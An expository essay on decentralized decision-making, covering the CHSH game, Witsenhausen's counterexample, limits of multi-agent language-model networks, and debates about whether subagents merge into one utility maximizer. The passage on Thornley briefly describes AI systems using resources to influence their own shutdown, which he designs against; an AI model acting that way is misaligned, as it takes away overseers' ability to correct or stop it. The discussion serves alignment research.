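John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls a team of this kind a distributed Bayesian agent. In his example, some friends want to watch a film, so Wentworth checks Netflix while a friend looks through a pile of DVDs. The friend doesn't find the film and, not having heard from Wentworth, checks Netflix too. A single person who checked Netflix twice would have forgotten something. But if checking takes one minute and getting a reply takes five, the friend finds out sooner by checking. The group is pursuing one goal sensibly,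 although no single record of what it knows would explain its behaviour.

Under Wentworth's rule, each decider chooses the action that maximizes E[u(X) | Y], where X is the outcome the group cares about and Y is the information available for that action, together with expectations about how the others will act. The decider can ignore situations that Y rules out, because the action makes no difference in them. A good plan must meet this condition, but the $4.50 plan meets it too. A group can therefore be a distributed Bayesian agent in Wentworth's sense and still be stuck with the wrong plan.

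### A game for two sites

How much can a team lose by not communicating, even with the best possible plan? Physicists use a small game, named CHSH after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, in which the answer is exact. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, describe it as a cooperative game of incomplete information. Frankfurt receives a random bit x and Singapore an independent random bit y, each 0 or 1 with equal chances. Frankfurt answers with a bit a and Singapore with a bit b, before any message could cross between them. They win if

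a XOR b = x AND y

The left side is 1 if the answers differ, and the right side is 1 only if both questions are 1. So the offices should give the same answer unless both receive a 1.

| x | y | To win, the answers must | If both always answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match | win |
| 0 | 1 | match | win |
| 1 | 0 | match | win |
| 1 | 1 | differ | lose |

Always answering 0 wins 75% of the time, and no plan does better. If Frankfurt answers a₀ to 0 and a₁ to 1, and Singapore answers b₀ and b₁, then winning the first row requires a₀ = b₀, the second a₀ = b₁, and the third a₁ = b₀. A plan that wins all three must therefore have four equal answers, so it loses the fourth row, which requires a₁ ≠ b₁. Each office has four possible rules, which makes 16 plans. Eight win three rows and the other eight win only one.

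The offices cannot improve their average result by tossing coins, even if both see the same coin. A randomized plan is a mixture of the 16 fixed plans, so its average result cannot exceed that of the best fixed plan. Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022) prove this in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* for all team problems with finitely many states and actions in which no part's action affects what another observes.

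If Frankfurt can send one bit to Singapore, they win every time. Frankfurt sends x and answers 0, and Singapore answers x AND y.

Planning several decisions together can also help. Suppose the offices receive the questions for ten independent rounds at once and have to win all ten. If they play each round separately, they succeed 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) proves that the chance of winning all n rounds is at most ((1 + √5)/4)ⁿ, which is about 12% for ten rounds. It also proves that the best plans approach this bound's rate of about 0.809 per round as the number of rounds grows. Such plans make errors in different rounds occur together, since losing two rounds is no worse than losing one.

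### The value of communication

The value of communication is the best average result the team can reach with a given message minus the best it can reach without it. In the two-site game, sending one bit raises the best win rate by 25 percentage points. If a win pays $1, the team should send the bit if it costs less than 25 cents.

In the spare-machine example with $10 jobs, a one-bit message is worth $2.50. Frankfurt tells Singapore whether it has a job, Singapore claims the machine if Frankfurt doesn't need it, and the average rises from $5.00 to $7.50. When the offices buy computing time, a message is worth nothing because they already buy the right total. The value of a message between the same two offices over the same link therefore depends on the decision they are making.

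Acting at once can pay more than waiting for the message. If an immediate win pays $1, the offices should wait only if a late one still pays more than 75 cents. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* recounts that Marschak and Radner studied this trade-off between timely and complete information in their later work. A small summary is often enough. In another of Wentworth's examples, a cashier in New York doesn't need to know what happens at one station of an assembly line in Shenzhen, only that each item now costs ten cents more to make.

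### Correlation without messages

The offices can win more than 75% of the time without sending anything if they use quantum physics. Before the game, each office gets one of two particles prepared in a shared, or entangled, state. It measures its particle at an angle that depends on its question and answers with the result. In the plan Cleve and colleagues describe, Frankfurt uses 0° for x = 0 and 45° for x = 1, while Singapore uses 22.5° for y = 0 and −22.5° for y = 1. If the two angles differ by d, the answers match with probability cos² d.

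In the first three rows of the table, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the answers match 85.4% of the time. In the last row they differ by 67.5°, so the answers differ 85.4% of the time. The team therefore wins with probability cos²(22.5°), or (2 + √2)/4, whatever the questions are, and no entangled plan can do better. Each answer on its own is still a fair coin toss, so neither office learns the other's question. Letting the offices communicate would now raise their chance of winning by only 14.6 percentage points, to 100%.

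Entanglement does not always help. Deshpande and Kulkarni studied two observers who each receive a noisy reading of a bit and combine their answers with XOR to estimate it. Without entanglement, the best plan ignores the less accurate observer's reading. Entanglement lowers the average penalty for errors only if the readings are informative enough, neither observer is much more accurate than the other, and the two kinds of error are similarly important. Entanglement is also expensive and fragile, as *The Quantum Advantage in Binary Teams and the Coordination Dilemma* (2023) points out. For ordinary data centres, 75% is the realistic limit.

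### Why good plans are hard to find

In the two-site game, a planner can check all 16 plans by hand. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a far harder problem with only two decisions. Lu and Li (2026) state it as follows in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. A number X₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees X₀ exactly and can shift it by any amount U₁, for a penalty of k²U₁². The second controller sees the shifted number plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts an amount of its choice from the shifted number. The final penalty is the square of whatever remains.

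If the second controller knew what the first had seen, it could subtract X₀ exactly and the total cost would be zero. Without that knowledge, nonlinear rules can beat the best linear ones, even though the costs are quadratic and the uncertainty is normal. In the classic case, with σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best pair of linear rules has a total cost of about 0.96. The total cost drops to about 0.40 if the first controller moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5. The second controller can then usually tell which of the two values it was, despite the noise, and remove nearly all of it.

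The first controller's shift works as a message because it changes what the second controller sees, which is also why Radner's theorem does not apply. Similarly, two parts of a system may still be able to communicate after a designer removes the link between them, if one part can observe the effects of the other's actions. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the difficulty remains even if the controllers also have a separate channel. They show that in two variants of the problem, rules that round the number to a set of spaced values can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, extend the problem to a chain of controllers, in which every action except the last both steers the number and signals to the next controller.

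In October 2026, Lu and Li became the first to determine exactly when linear rules are best. When σ is at most 0.5, they are always best. For larger σ, they are best only if the penalty for shifting the number is high enough. At σ = 5, the boundary is k ≈ 1.98, almost ten times the classic value. Below the boundary, the best first rule is so irregular that the ratio between the shifted number and the original never approaches a fixed value, however large the original is. Lu and Li conclude that no rule from a very broad class of regular functions can be exactly optimal there. Simple rules may still come close enough for an engineer's purposes.

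Planning becomes harder still when a team acts over many steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compare three versions of the problem, each with fewer steps than the world has states. If one agent sees the state completely, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If one agent sees the state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably rules out a polynomial method. With two or more agents who each see different parts, the problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial method can solve it, and exact solutions probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

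Planning for agents with different information is hard partly because each agent has so many possible rules to follow. After ten yes-or-no observations, an agent could have any of 1,024 records. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for assigning one of two actions to each record, and the planner has to choose one that fits the other agents' rules.

In their proof, Bernstein and colleagues turn a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a large square grid can be covered with tiles from a fixed set so that neighbouring tiles fit and a given tile lies in the corner. In the team version, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same square, name tiles that don't fit for neighbouring squares, or break the corner rule.

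A single agent that saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit together. Two separate agents can be certain not to lose only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid, because each must be ready for any square the other might have. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the environment can specify a square in 20 bits, but the agents' plan has to cover more than a million squares.

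These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and some teams are much easier to plan for. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete when each agent's actions and observations don't affect the others' parts of the world and the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. NP-complete problems are still hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A more capable planner can find better approximations and handle larger cases, but it can't change how quickly the computation needed in the worst case grows.

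### A network of language models and a central decider

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (March 2026), Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi used decision theory to prove that no network of language models passing work to one another can have a lower expected loss than an ideal central decider with the same outside information. The result covers any finite network in which messages do not loop. The network's final action depends only on the outside information and on random choices inside the network, so the central decider could imitate the whole network and do at least as well.

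No real model reasons perfectly, as the ideal decider does, so a team of models may beat a single model with the same documents, for instance because the single model overlooks things in a long file. A later version of the paper, from October 2026, splits the risk into a part that remains even if the planner makes the best use of its information and a part that comes from using it badly. Running a test or opening another record can reduce the first part, but rereading the same reports can reduce only the second.

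Ao and colleagues also calculated exactly what a compressed message costs. Let Y be the correct answer, H the information before compression and M the message. With logarithmic loss, a forecaster pays −log q after giving probability q to the answer that turns out to be correct. If V(M) and V(H) are the lowest expected losses with the message and with the full information, then

V(M) − V(H) = I(Y; H | M)

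The right side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much H would still reveal about Y to someone who already has M. Suppose a long file H shows which of four equally likely answers is correct, but the message M reveals only whether the answer is among the first two. Someone who reads the file has no loss, while someone who reads only the message gives probability 1/2 to each of two answers and loses one bit. A two-bit message that names the answer would eliminate this loss, however long the file is. In a chain of models, the losses at each step add up. In the team's tests, accuracy fell sharply when later models saw only prose relayed by earlier ones.

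Two messages of the same length can leave the recipient with different amounts of work. In an example from the October version, a service centre has twelve appointments and room for eleven, so finding an outside provider for any one appointment would solve the problem. A specialist can report either whether one particular provider is free or whether any provider is. If that particular provider is free, the first report completes the plan at once. If the second report is positive, it shows only that checking the records again will complete the plan. Which report is better depends on how much effort that extra check takes.

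When all the models start from the same evidence, the design problem reduces to choosing one good message for the final model. Ao and colleagues note that this simplification fails if the models have private information, and cite Witsenhausen's problem as the reason. The network still can't outperform the central decider, but finding the best network becomes a team decision problem again.

### The standard that a well-planned team meets

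A team with the best possible rules is jointly optimal by definition. It also maximizes expected utility in one sense, since its plan has the highest average value, under one utility function and one set of probabilities, of all the plans that respect the limits on each part's information. But its actions may not be the best ones given everything the parts collectively know.

The system's behavior can be represented as the choices of a single decider with all the information only when full communication between its parts would not improve its results, as in the purchase of computing time. In the two-site game, an observer who assumed that one decider saw both bits would see it lose every round in which both were 1. The observer would have to conclude, wrongly, that the decider was incompetent or did not want to win those rounds.

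The best plan may still leave the team exploitable, as with the two price lists. All of this assumes the parts share a utility function. If they have different goals, the best plan for one part may not be the best for another, and the team decision problem no longer has a single quantity to maximize.

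## Whether parts with different goals come to act as one

Two parts of a system with different goals can each maximize their own expected utility and trade whenever both gain. AI alignment researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such trading turns the parts into a single expected-utility maximizer, with much of the argument using pizza as an example.

### A market without a utility function

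John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes someone who likes pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms best and plain cheese least. If they have a pizza with only one of those toppings, they won't trade it for a pizza with only the other. Their preference is incomplete, which differs from indifference because an indifferent person would swap one for the other for free. Nobody can exploit this preference, because no series of trades they accept leads back to the pizza they started with.

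If one member of a committee wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and every change needs both votes, the committee will keep whichever topping it already has. Each member is a subagent, with its own utility function and a veto over trades that would leave it worse off. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options, although it may need more than two members.

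His main real-world example is a market. Suppose the Frankfurt and Singapore offices have separate budgets. Frankfurt spends three quarters of its money on computing hours and the rest on storage, and Singapore does the reverse. An hour and a unit of storage each cost $1. If Frankfurt has $300 and Singapore has $100, together they buy 250 hours and 150 units of storage. If Singapore has $300 and Frankfurt has $100, they buy 150 hours and 250 units. A single buyer with a utility function over hours and storage would choose the same basket both times, unless the two baskets were exactly tied. The offices' combined purchases depend on how the money is divided between them, which an outsider who sees only prices and totals cannot observe. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning that no single buyer would make the same choices.

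The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected that the market's utility function could depend on who owns what, not only on the totals. Wentworth replied that the market would still pass up free gains. Suppose one offer takes an hour from Frankfurt and gives Singapore two units of storage, and another takes two units from Singapore and gives Frankfurt three hours. Frankfurt vetoes the first and Singapore vetoes the second, although accepting both would give the system two more hours and leave its storage unchanged. Soares answered that competent traders would accept both, and Frankfurt would give Singapore one of the extra hours. Wentworth eventually agreed.

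### The pizza contract

Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, worked out Soares's objection for two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive three offers to exchange their current pizza for one with a random topping, and either of them can veto each trade. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to assign anchovy the same value as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni a higher value than mushroom.

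John and David can sign a contract before the offers begin. John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. This could be a bad deal for David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni come up much more often than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use a random draw at the signing to decide whether each promise is binding, and set the probabilities so that the pair end up with anchovy exactly as often as they would without the contract.

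Suppose John and David start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. There are then 64 equally likely sequences of three offers, which end as follows:

| Rule | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can veto | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| Both promises always bind | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| John's always binds, David's with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 |

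The last row gives averages over the random draw. It differs from the first row only in that three mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni pizzas. Average utility rises from 3.23 to 3.28 for both John and David.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever a group prefers B to A but cannot rank C against either. If no such trio is left, the options fall into sets that the group can rank, and it has no preference between options in the same set. Numbering the sets from worst to best gives a utility function. The group then has nothing more to gain from contracts, so they conclude that subagents have an incentive to keep contracting until they act as one utility maximizer. They present this as a sketch, not a rigorous proof, and bargaining could still break down. They also challenge economists who say that real markets have no representative agent, arguing that anyone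 who arranged the missing contracts could charge for it.

The pizza contract improves John and David's overall chances, but no sequence of offers leaves them with a topping that both prefer to the one they would have had under the veto rule. Whenever the results differ, one of the two toppings is anchovy, which they cannot rank against the other. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that an agent must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes, which here means preferring the contract. Francis and Gustafsson reject a rival principle, under which John and David could keep their vetoes because the veto rule never leads to a worse result than the contract would have.

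### The dispute over completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had argued a few months earlier that no theorem supports the original coherence argument. Such a theorem would have to show that an agent that does not maximize expected utility risks choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not show that agents who violate their axioms lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, as do Gustafsson's money pump arguments for the axioms other than completeness.

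Much therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped, that is, led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley considers an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. The agent could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar. But its preferences never require it to make both swaps, and it can avoid such losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

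Thornley replied to the pizza argument that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of deciding, in which the agent vetoes trades without looking ahead. He proposed the Caprice Rule, which lets an agent follow any plan unless another available plan leads to something it prefers. If the agent knows it will be able to swap anchovy for pepperoni later, it trades its mushroom pizza for anchovy now. It avoids the loss without completing its preferences. An agent that does not foresee the pepperoni offer will not know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

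The dispute matters in practice for Thornley, who hopes to design AI systems that have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, so that they will not use resources to influence the decision. This design would not work if capable systems tended to form preferences where they had none.

Wentworth answered that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades will come. When John and David hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, they cannot tell whether anyone will offer pepperoni afterwards. He also suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because they left out most of the trades that could happen in a larger world. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain trade as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, which the agent would accept, taking the anchovy is an even gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. The agent may prefer that gamble,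 prefer mushroom, or have no preference between them. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. But Thornley conceded that an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, since filling one need not lead to any choice that it now disprefers.

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved a version of Thornley's claim. Under Petersen's rule, the agent picks any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another plan it now finds acceptable. If the agent's strict preferences never form a circle, this rule guarantees that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome.

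Petersen also asked whether a long series of choices would gradually complete the preferences. That can happen to a limited extent if the agent discovers options it had never considered. But some choices always remain arbitrary, including those between the best options from groups the agent cannot compare. Wentworth was not persuaded, because he thought the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that an agent offered the same choice again might pick differently, taking the album the first time and the egg the second, and that adding a dollar to one of them would not decide the choice.

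Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict an AI's behaviour, not to describe how it decides. But he also gives a reason why an AI might not want to make its successors consistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor might prefer A to C and pay to move from C to A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

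Thornley and Petersen seem to be right that nothing forces a single agent to fill the gaps in its preferences. The case for a contract is stronger when the parts are separate. The Caprice Rule requires someone to make one plan for the whole system, and John and David cannot follow a joint plan until they agree on it. Each then has to accept some trades he would have vetoed, whether or not the result counts as maximizing a utility function.

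### What distance does to the contract

Suppose John is in Frankfurt and David is in Singapore. Under the veto rule, whoever receives an offer has to ask the other, which takes at least 100 milliseconds. If the offer expires sooner, they miss out even on a sausage pizza they both want. If they share one complete ranking, either can accept an offer alone, as long as he knows which pizza they currently have. Distance therefore makes the contract more valuable, but also harder to agree on and keep.

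John and David have to settle the terms of their contract before the offers begin, and the terms may soon be out of date. Wentworth and Lorell note that a mushroom pizza is worth more if many vegetarians are waiting to trade their sausage pizzas for it, and less as the time left for trading runs out. The contract would need a rule for changing the ranking in response to such news. If the news reaches Frankfurt first, the two sites will use different rankings until the other site receives it.

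They also need similar beliefs about the offers. The probability of 2/3 for David's promise depends on every topping being equally likely. If David has seen many pepperoni offers in Singapore that John has not heard about, he will expect to give up more anchovy than John expects him to, and there may be no probability they would both agree to. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make up for differing beliefs, but those are also contracts.

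Finally, something has to enforce the promises. Suppose the pair have anchovy, David's promise is binding, and he is offered pepperoni in Singapore but would rather keep the anchovy. If John cannot observe the offers there, David can turn this one down and report that none came. If John expects that, he has little reason to give up his own veto. A designer who controls both sites can write the promises into the software. Sites with different owners need records that both owners trust, and the burden of keeping them may outweigh the contract's benefits.

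### Combining utility functions

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what the utility function of a merged agent must look like. Suppose that all the members of a group maximize expected utility and use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group itself maximizes expected utility, and that it agrees with its members whenever they all agree. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

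U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If John's and David's utilities have equal weight, mushroom scores 3, anchovy 4, pepperoni 5 and sausage 8, the same order as in their contract. If David's counts twice as much as John's, anchovy and pepperoni tie at 7. The merged agent can then choose between them at random without loss, as it does when David's promise binds only two thirds of the time. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the members still have to bargain over them.

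Harsanyi's rule fails when the members have different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27 (0.9 × 30).

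Both prefer the second policy, but no robot with fixed weights would follow it. Whatever the colour, the robot gives Alice the cake if her weight is more than two thirds, gives Bob the cake if her weight is less than one third, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between. If her weight is exactly one third or two thirds, the robot may choose between two of these actions, but one player still expects less than 27.

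Critch proved that a policy leaves no mutual gain unused only if, after each observation o, it maximizes

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[U_A | o] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[U_B | o]

Here P_A(o) is the probability Alice gave to what the robot has observed, and E_A[U_A | o] is the utility she would now expect, given her own beliefs. P_B and E_B are the same for Bob. If the weights start equal, they become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour once the robot sees red. Influence therefore moves to whoever predicts the observations better. Bob accepts this in advance because he expects to gain from it. If both give every observation the same probability, the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the paper, derives the same special case.

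The robot is still formally an expected-utility maximizer. It acts as if a hidden coin had decided both how the world works and whose wishes count, so that either Alice is right about the facts and her utility matters, or Bob is right and his does. No one believes in this coin, which Critch calls a fiction. An observer who tried to infer the robot's goals from its behaviour would see them change with the evidence.

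Critch's result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account, which is hard to achieve between distant sites. If Singapore has seen things that Frankfurt has not, Frankfurt should treat Singapore's opinion as evidence before betting against it. Critch suggests that one player might give up some weight in return for the other's information, but leaves the method for future work. Each player may also gain by misstating its beliefs or goals, and the formula does not prevent this.

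### Votes that contradict each other

A group can also fail to form consistent opinions. Suppose three offices vote on whether to buy computing hours from a new supplier, and all agree that the system should buy only if the price is fair and the supplier is reliable.

| | Is the price fair? | Is the supplier reliable? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No |
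| Tokyo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each office's votes are consistent, but each of the two reasons for buying wins a majority, and a majority still votes against buying. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting method can always avoid such results if it allows every consistent set of opinions, treats all voters alike, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

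The offices can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the price and the supplier and letting those answers determine the purchase. The system then buys, although two of its three offices are against it. This also gives Singapore a reason to lie, because voting that the price is unfair would change the majority on that question and stop the purchase. Distance can also hide the contradiction. If a different office counts the votes on each question, every count will be correct, and nobody will notice the problem until someone compares the results.

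### Coalitions and trust

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that merging into one utility maximizer is the right ideal. He distinguishes centralized agents from distributed agents, whose parts are more autonomous. Distributed agents are less efficient but more robust, meaning they cope better with situations nobody predicted. If the parts of a centralized agent all obey one leader, for example, an opponent can control the whole by impersonating or corrupting that leader. Ngo admits that robustness is hard to define exactly, because it concerns events that nobody has listed in advance.

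Ngo illustrates the weakness of Harsanyi's rule with Alice and Bob again, now assuming that each values every extra piece of cake as much as the last. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent to who gets it. They could toss a coin to decide whose utility counts for more, but the loser would then want to break the agreement. Alice and Bob can also lie about their utilities. Ngo therefore prefers procedures in which each part does best by being honest, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

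Ngo calls a system that would combine the efficiency of a centralized agent with the robustness of a distributed one a "coalitional agent". In his proposal, the parts would bet on a prediction market to form the system's beliefs, bid in auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. He suspects that expected-utility maximizers bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something similar, but calls the work vague and tentative.

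One reader objected that Alice and Bob would want a deal that could not be improved for both of them, and that any such deal amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after a coin toss. Another pointed out that a merged agent could give each cake to whichever of them is easier to supply, so that both expect more than they would get from an equal split. Ngo replied that each would then exaggerate how hard it is to supply the other or themselves, depending on which helped, and that whoever got no cake would want to leave. The critics are right about which deal is best in theory, but Ngo's objection is that the parts may be unable to reach it or keep it. This problem is more serious when they cannot easily check on each other.

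Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory, pointed out that the parts might share the same values. They would then have no reason to lie to each other or to take resources at each other's expense. Agents with different goals might come to share values by all adopting a compromise, or a group that started with the same goals, such as copies of one agent, might outcompete the rest. Dai objected to calling such a group centralized, because no member has to obey another.

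Ngo answered that agents can share values without trusting each other. He gave the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but cannot act together to remove him. Dai replied that by shared values he meant having exactly the same utility function over the state of the world, which these citizens do not, because each would rather let others take the risk. Ngo maintained that even agents with the same utility function might not cooperate, because each may be unsure that the other has the same values.

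Suppose Frankfurt and Singapore have the same goal, and Singapore could achieve 10% more than Frankfurt could with money that Frankfurt holds. If Singapore had a different goal, the money would be wasted from Frankfurt's point of view. Frankfurt should therefore send the money only if it is more than about 91% sure that they share a goal (1 ÷ 1.1). If it is only 90% sure, it keeps the money, and they achieve less of the goal they do share. Dai is right that shared values remove the motive to cheat, but the parts need evidence of those values before they can benefit from them.

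In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that this area lacks a good mathematical theory. He asks for one that describes a company and its employees, or a mind and its competing drives, as the same kind of object at every level. A reader's comment gives a small example of what such a theory would have to explain. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. A player who expects the other to counter any fixed choice has a good reason to toss, so if both toss, each may be acting as if it had a goal. But the pair does not act as if it had a goal of its own, because whatever that goal was, one of the four fixed combinations of heads and tails would serve it at least as well as two tosses.

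### When joining benefits every part

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove several results about when a group can form without making any member worse off. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. The utility of an outcome o to agent i is log P_i(o), the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. This matches the usual training of language models, which rewards them for giving a high probability to the text that comes next.

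The group also has a distribution, and there are two standard ways to form it. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the members' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them instead:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Logarithmic pooling corresponds to adding the members' utilities with these weights, as in Harsanyi's rule. A member benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

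With only two possible outcomes, no member can benefit unless another loses, because the pooled probability always lies between those of the members. If two members favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose. Under linear pooling, no member can benefit without harming another, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing one member at random as dictator, which can be very bad for the rest.

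With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. Suppose Frankfurt gives 80% to a compromise, 19% to its own project and 1% to Singapore's, while Singapore gives 80% to the compromise, 19% to its own project and 1% to Frankfurt's. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives about 90% to the compromise and 5% to each project. Each office's average utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because the pool gives little weight to anything either office strongly dislikes. The linear average would give 80% to the compromise and 10% to each project, lowering each office's average utility to about −0.81.

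Lee and colleagues proved that for some sets of agents, every choice of positive weights leaves at least one member worse off. They also showed that a member can gain without all of its own parts gaining. For example, Frankfurt as a whole may benefit from joining Singapore while one of Frankfurt's subagents loses.

These results assume that an agent's goals and its predictions are the same thing, and they compare membership with the agent's own distribution, not with what it could achieve alone. They also don't identify any real subagents inside a neural network. Within those limits, they explain exactly why some parts would refuse to merge even if messages were instant and every promise were kept. A designer could still force such parts into one system, but the part that lost out would have a reason to undermine that system.

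## When gaps between distant parts can be exploited

Buyers and sellers in a market have different goals, and no contract merges them into one agent. Even so, a good usually costs about the same in different places, because anyone who notices a gap can buy where the price is low and sell where it is high. Economists call this the law of one price. Lamont and Thaler explain that an ounce of gold should cost the same in London as in Zurich, because otherwise gold would flow from one city to the other. The law should hold exactly in a competitive market without trading costs or barriers to trade. Real markets have trading costs and barriers, and some have also had long delays, so they offer evidence on how strongly the threat of exploitation pushes a spread-out system towards consistency.

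### More sites, more gaps

A system with 100 sites has 4,950 pairs of sites whose prices could differ, and one with n sites has n(n − 1)/2. Keeping the prices equal is easier than the number of pairs suggests, because all the pairs agree once 99 sites match the price at the hundredth. In general, n sites need at most n − 1 price changes.

The losses also grow more slowly than the number of pairs. Suppose each site independently sets a price for an hour of computing time, and these prices are normally distributed around $2.00 with a standard deviation of ten cents. Each site will buy or sell one hour a day. An outsider who buys from the cheaper of two sites and sells to the other makes about 11 cents a day on average. With 100 sites, the outsider can make at most about $7.90 a day on average, by buying from the 50 cheapest and selling to the 50 most expensive. That is 70 times as much, although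 there are 4,950 times as many pairs, because each site still has only one hour to trade. The average loss per site rises only from about six cents to eight.

Consistency is harder if every pair of sites makes its own arrangement. If 100 sites each had an internal currency and negotiated a separate exchange rate with each of the others, they would have 4,950 rates to set. An outsider could then profit by exchanging money around a loop of three sites, even if no single rate looked wrong. To prevent this, the sites can freely choose only 99 rates, the values of the other currencies in terms of the hundredth, and those determine the remaining 4,851.

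### How wide a gap can grow

Outsiders have more to exploit when a system has more sites, but not necessarily when those sites are farther apart, because outsiders' messages and goods have to cover the same distance. They can profit from a gap between two sites only if they connect the sites faster or more cheaply than the system does.

A simple model shows how much room this leaves. Someone who buys in one place to sell in another has to pay for the trade and takes the risk that the price will move before it is complete. If price changes on different days are independent, their variances add up, so the typical movement grows with the square root of the time. A gap then survives as long as it is smaller than

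c + σ√T

where c is the trading cost, σ is the standard deviation of the price change in one day, and T is the delay in days. The table uses a σ of 2%, a trading cost of 1% and a market that never closes.

| Delay | Price risk during the delay | Largest gap that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| 1 day | 2% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.0015% | 1.0015% |

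A system that needs ten days to react would leave a 5% gap alone, but an outsider who needs only one day would trade on it. The outsider could exploit gaps between 3% and 7.3%, but only while it is faster than the system. With a 50-millisecond link, such as the one between Frankfurt and Singapore, price risk hardly matters, so cheaper trading would do more to close gaps than a faster cable would.

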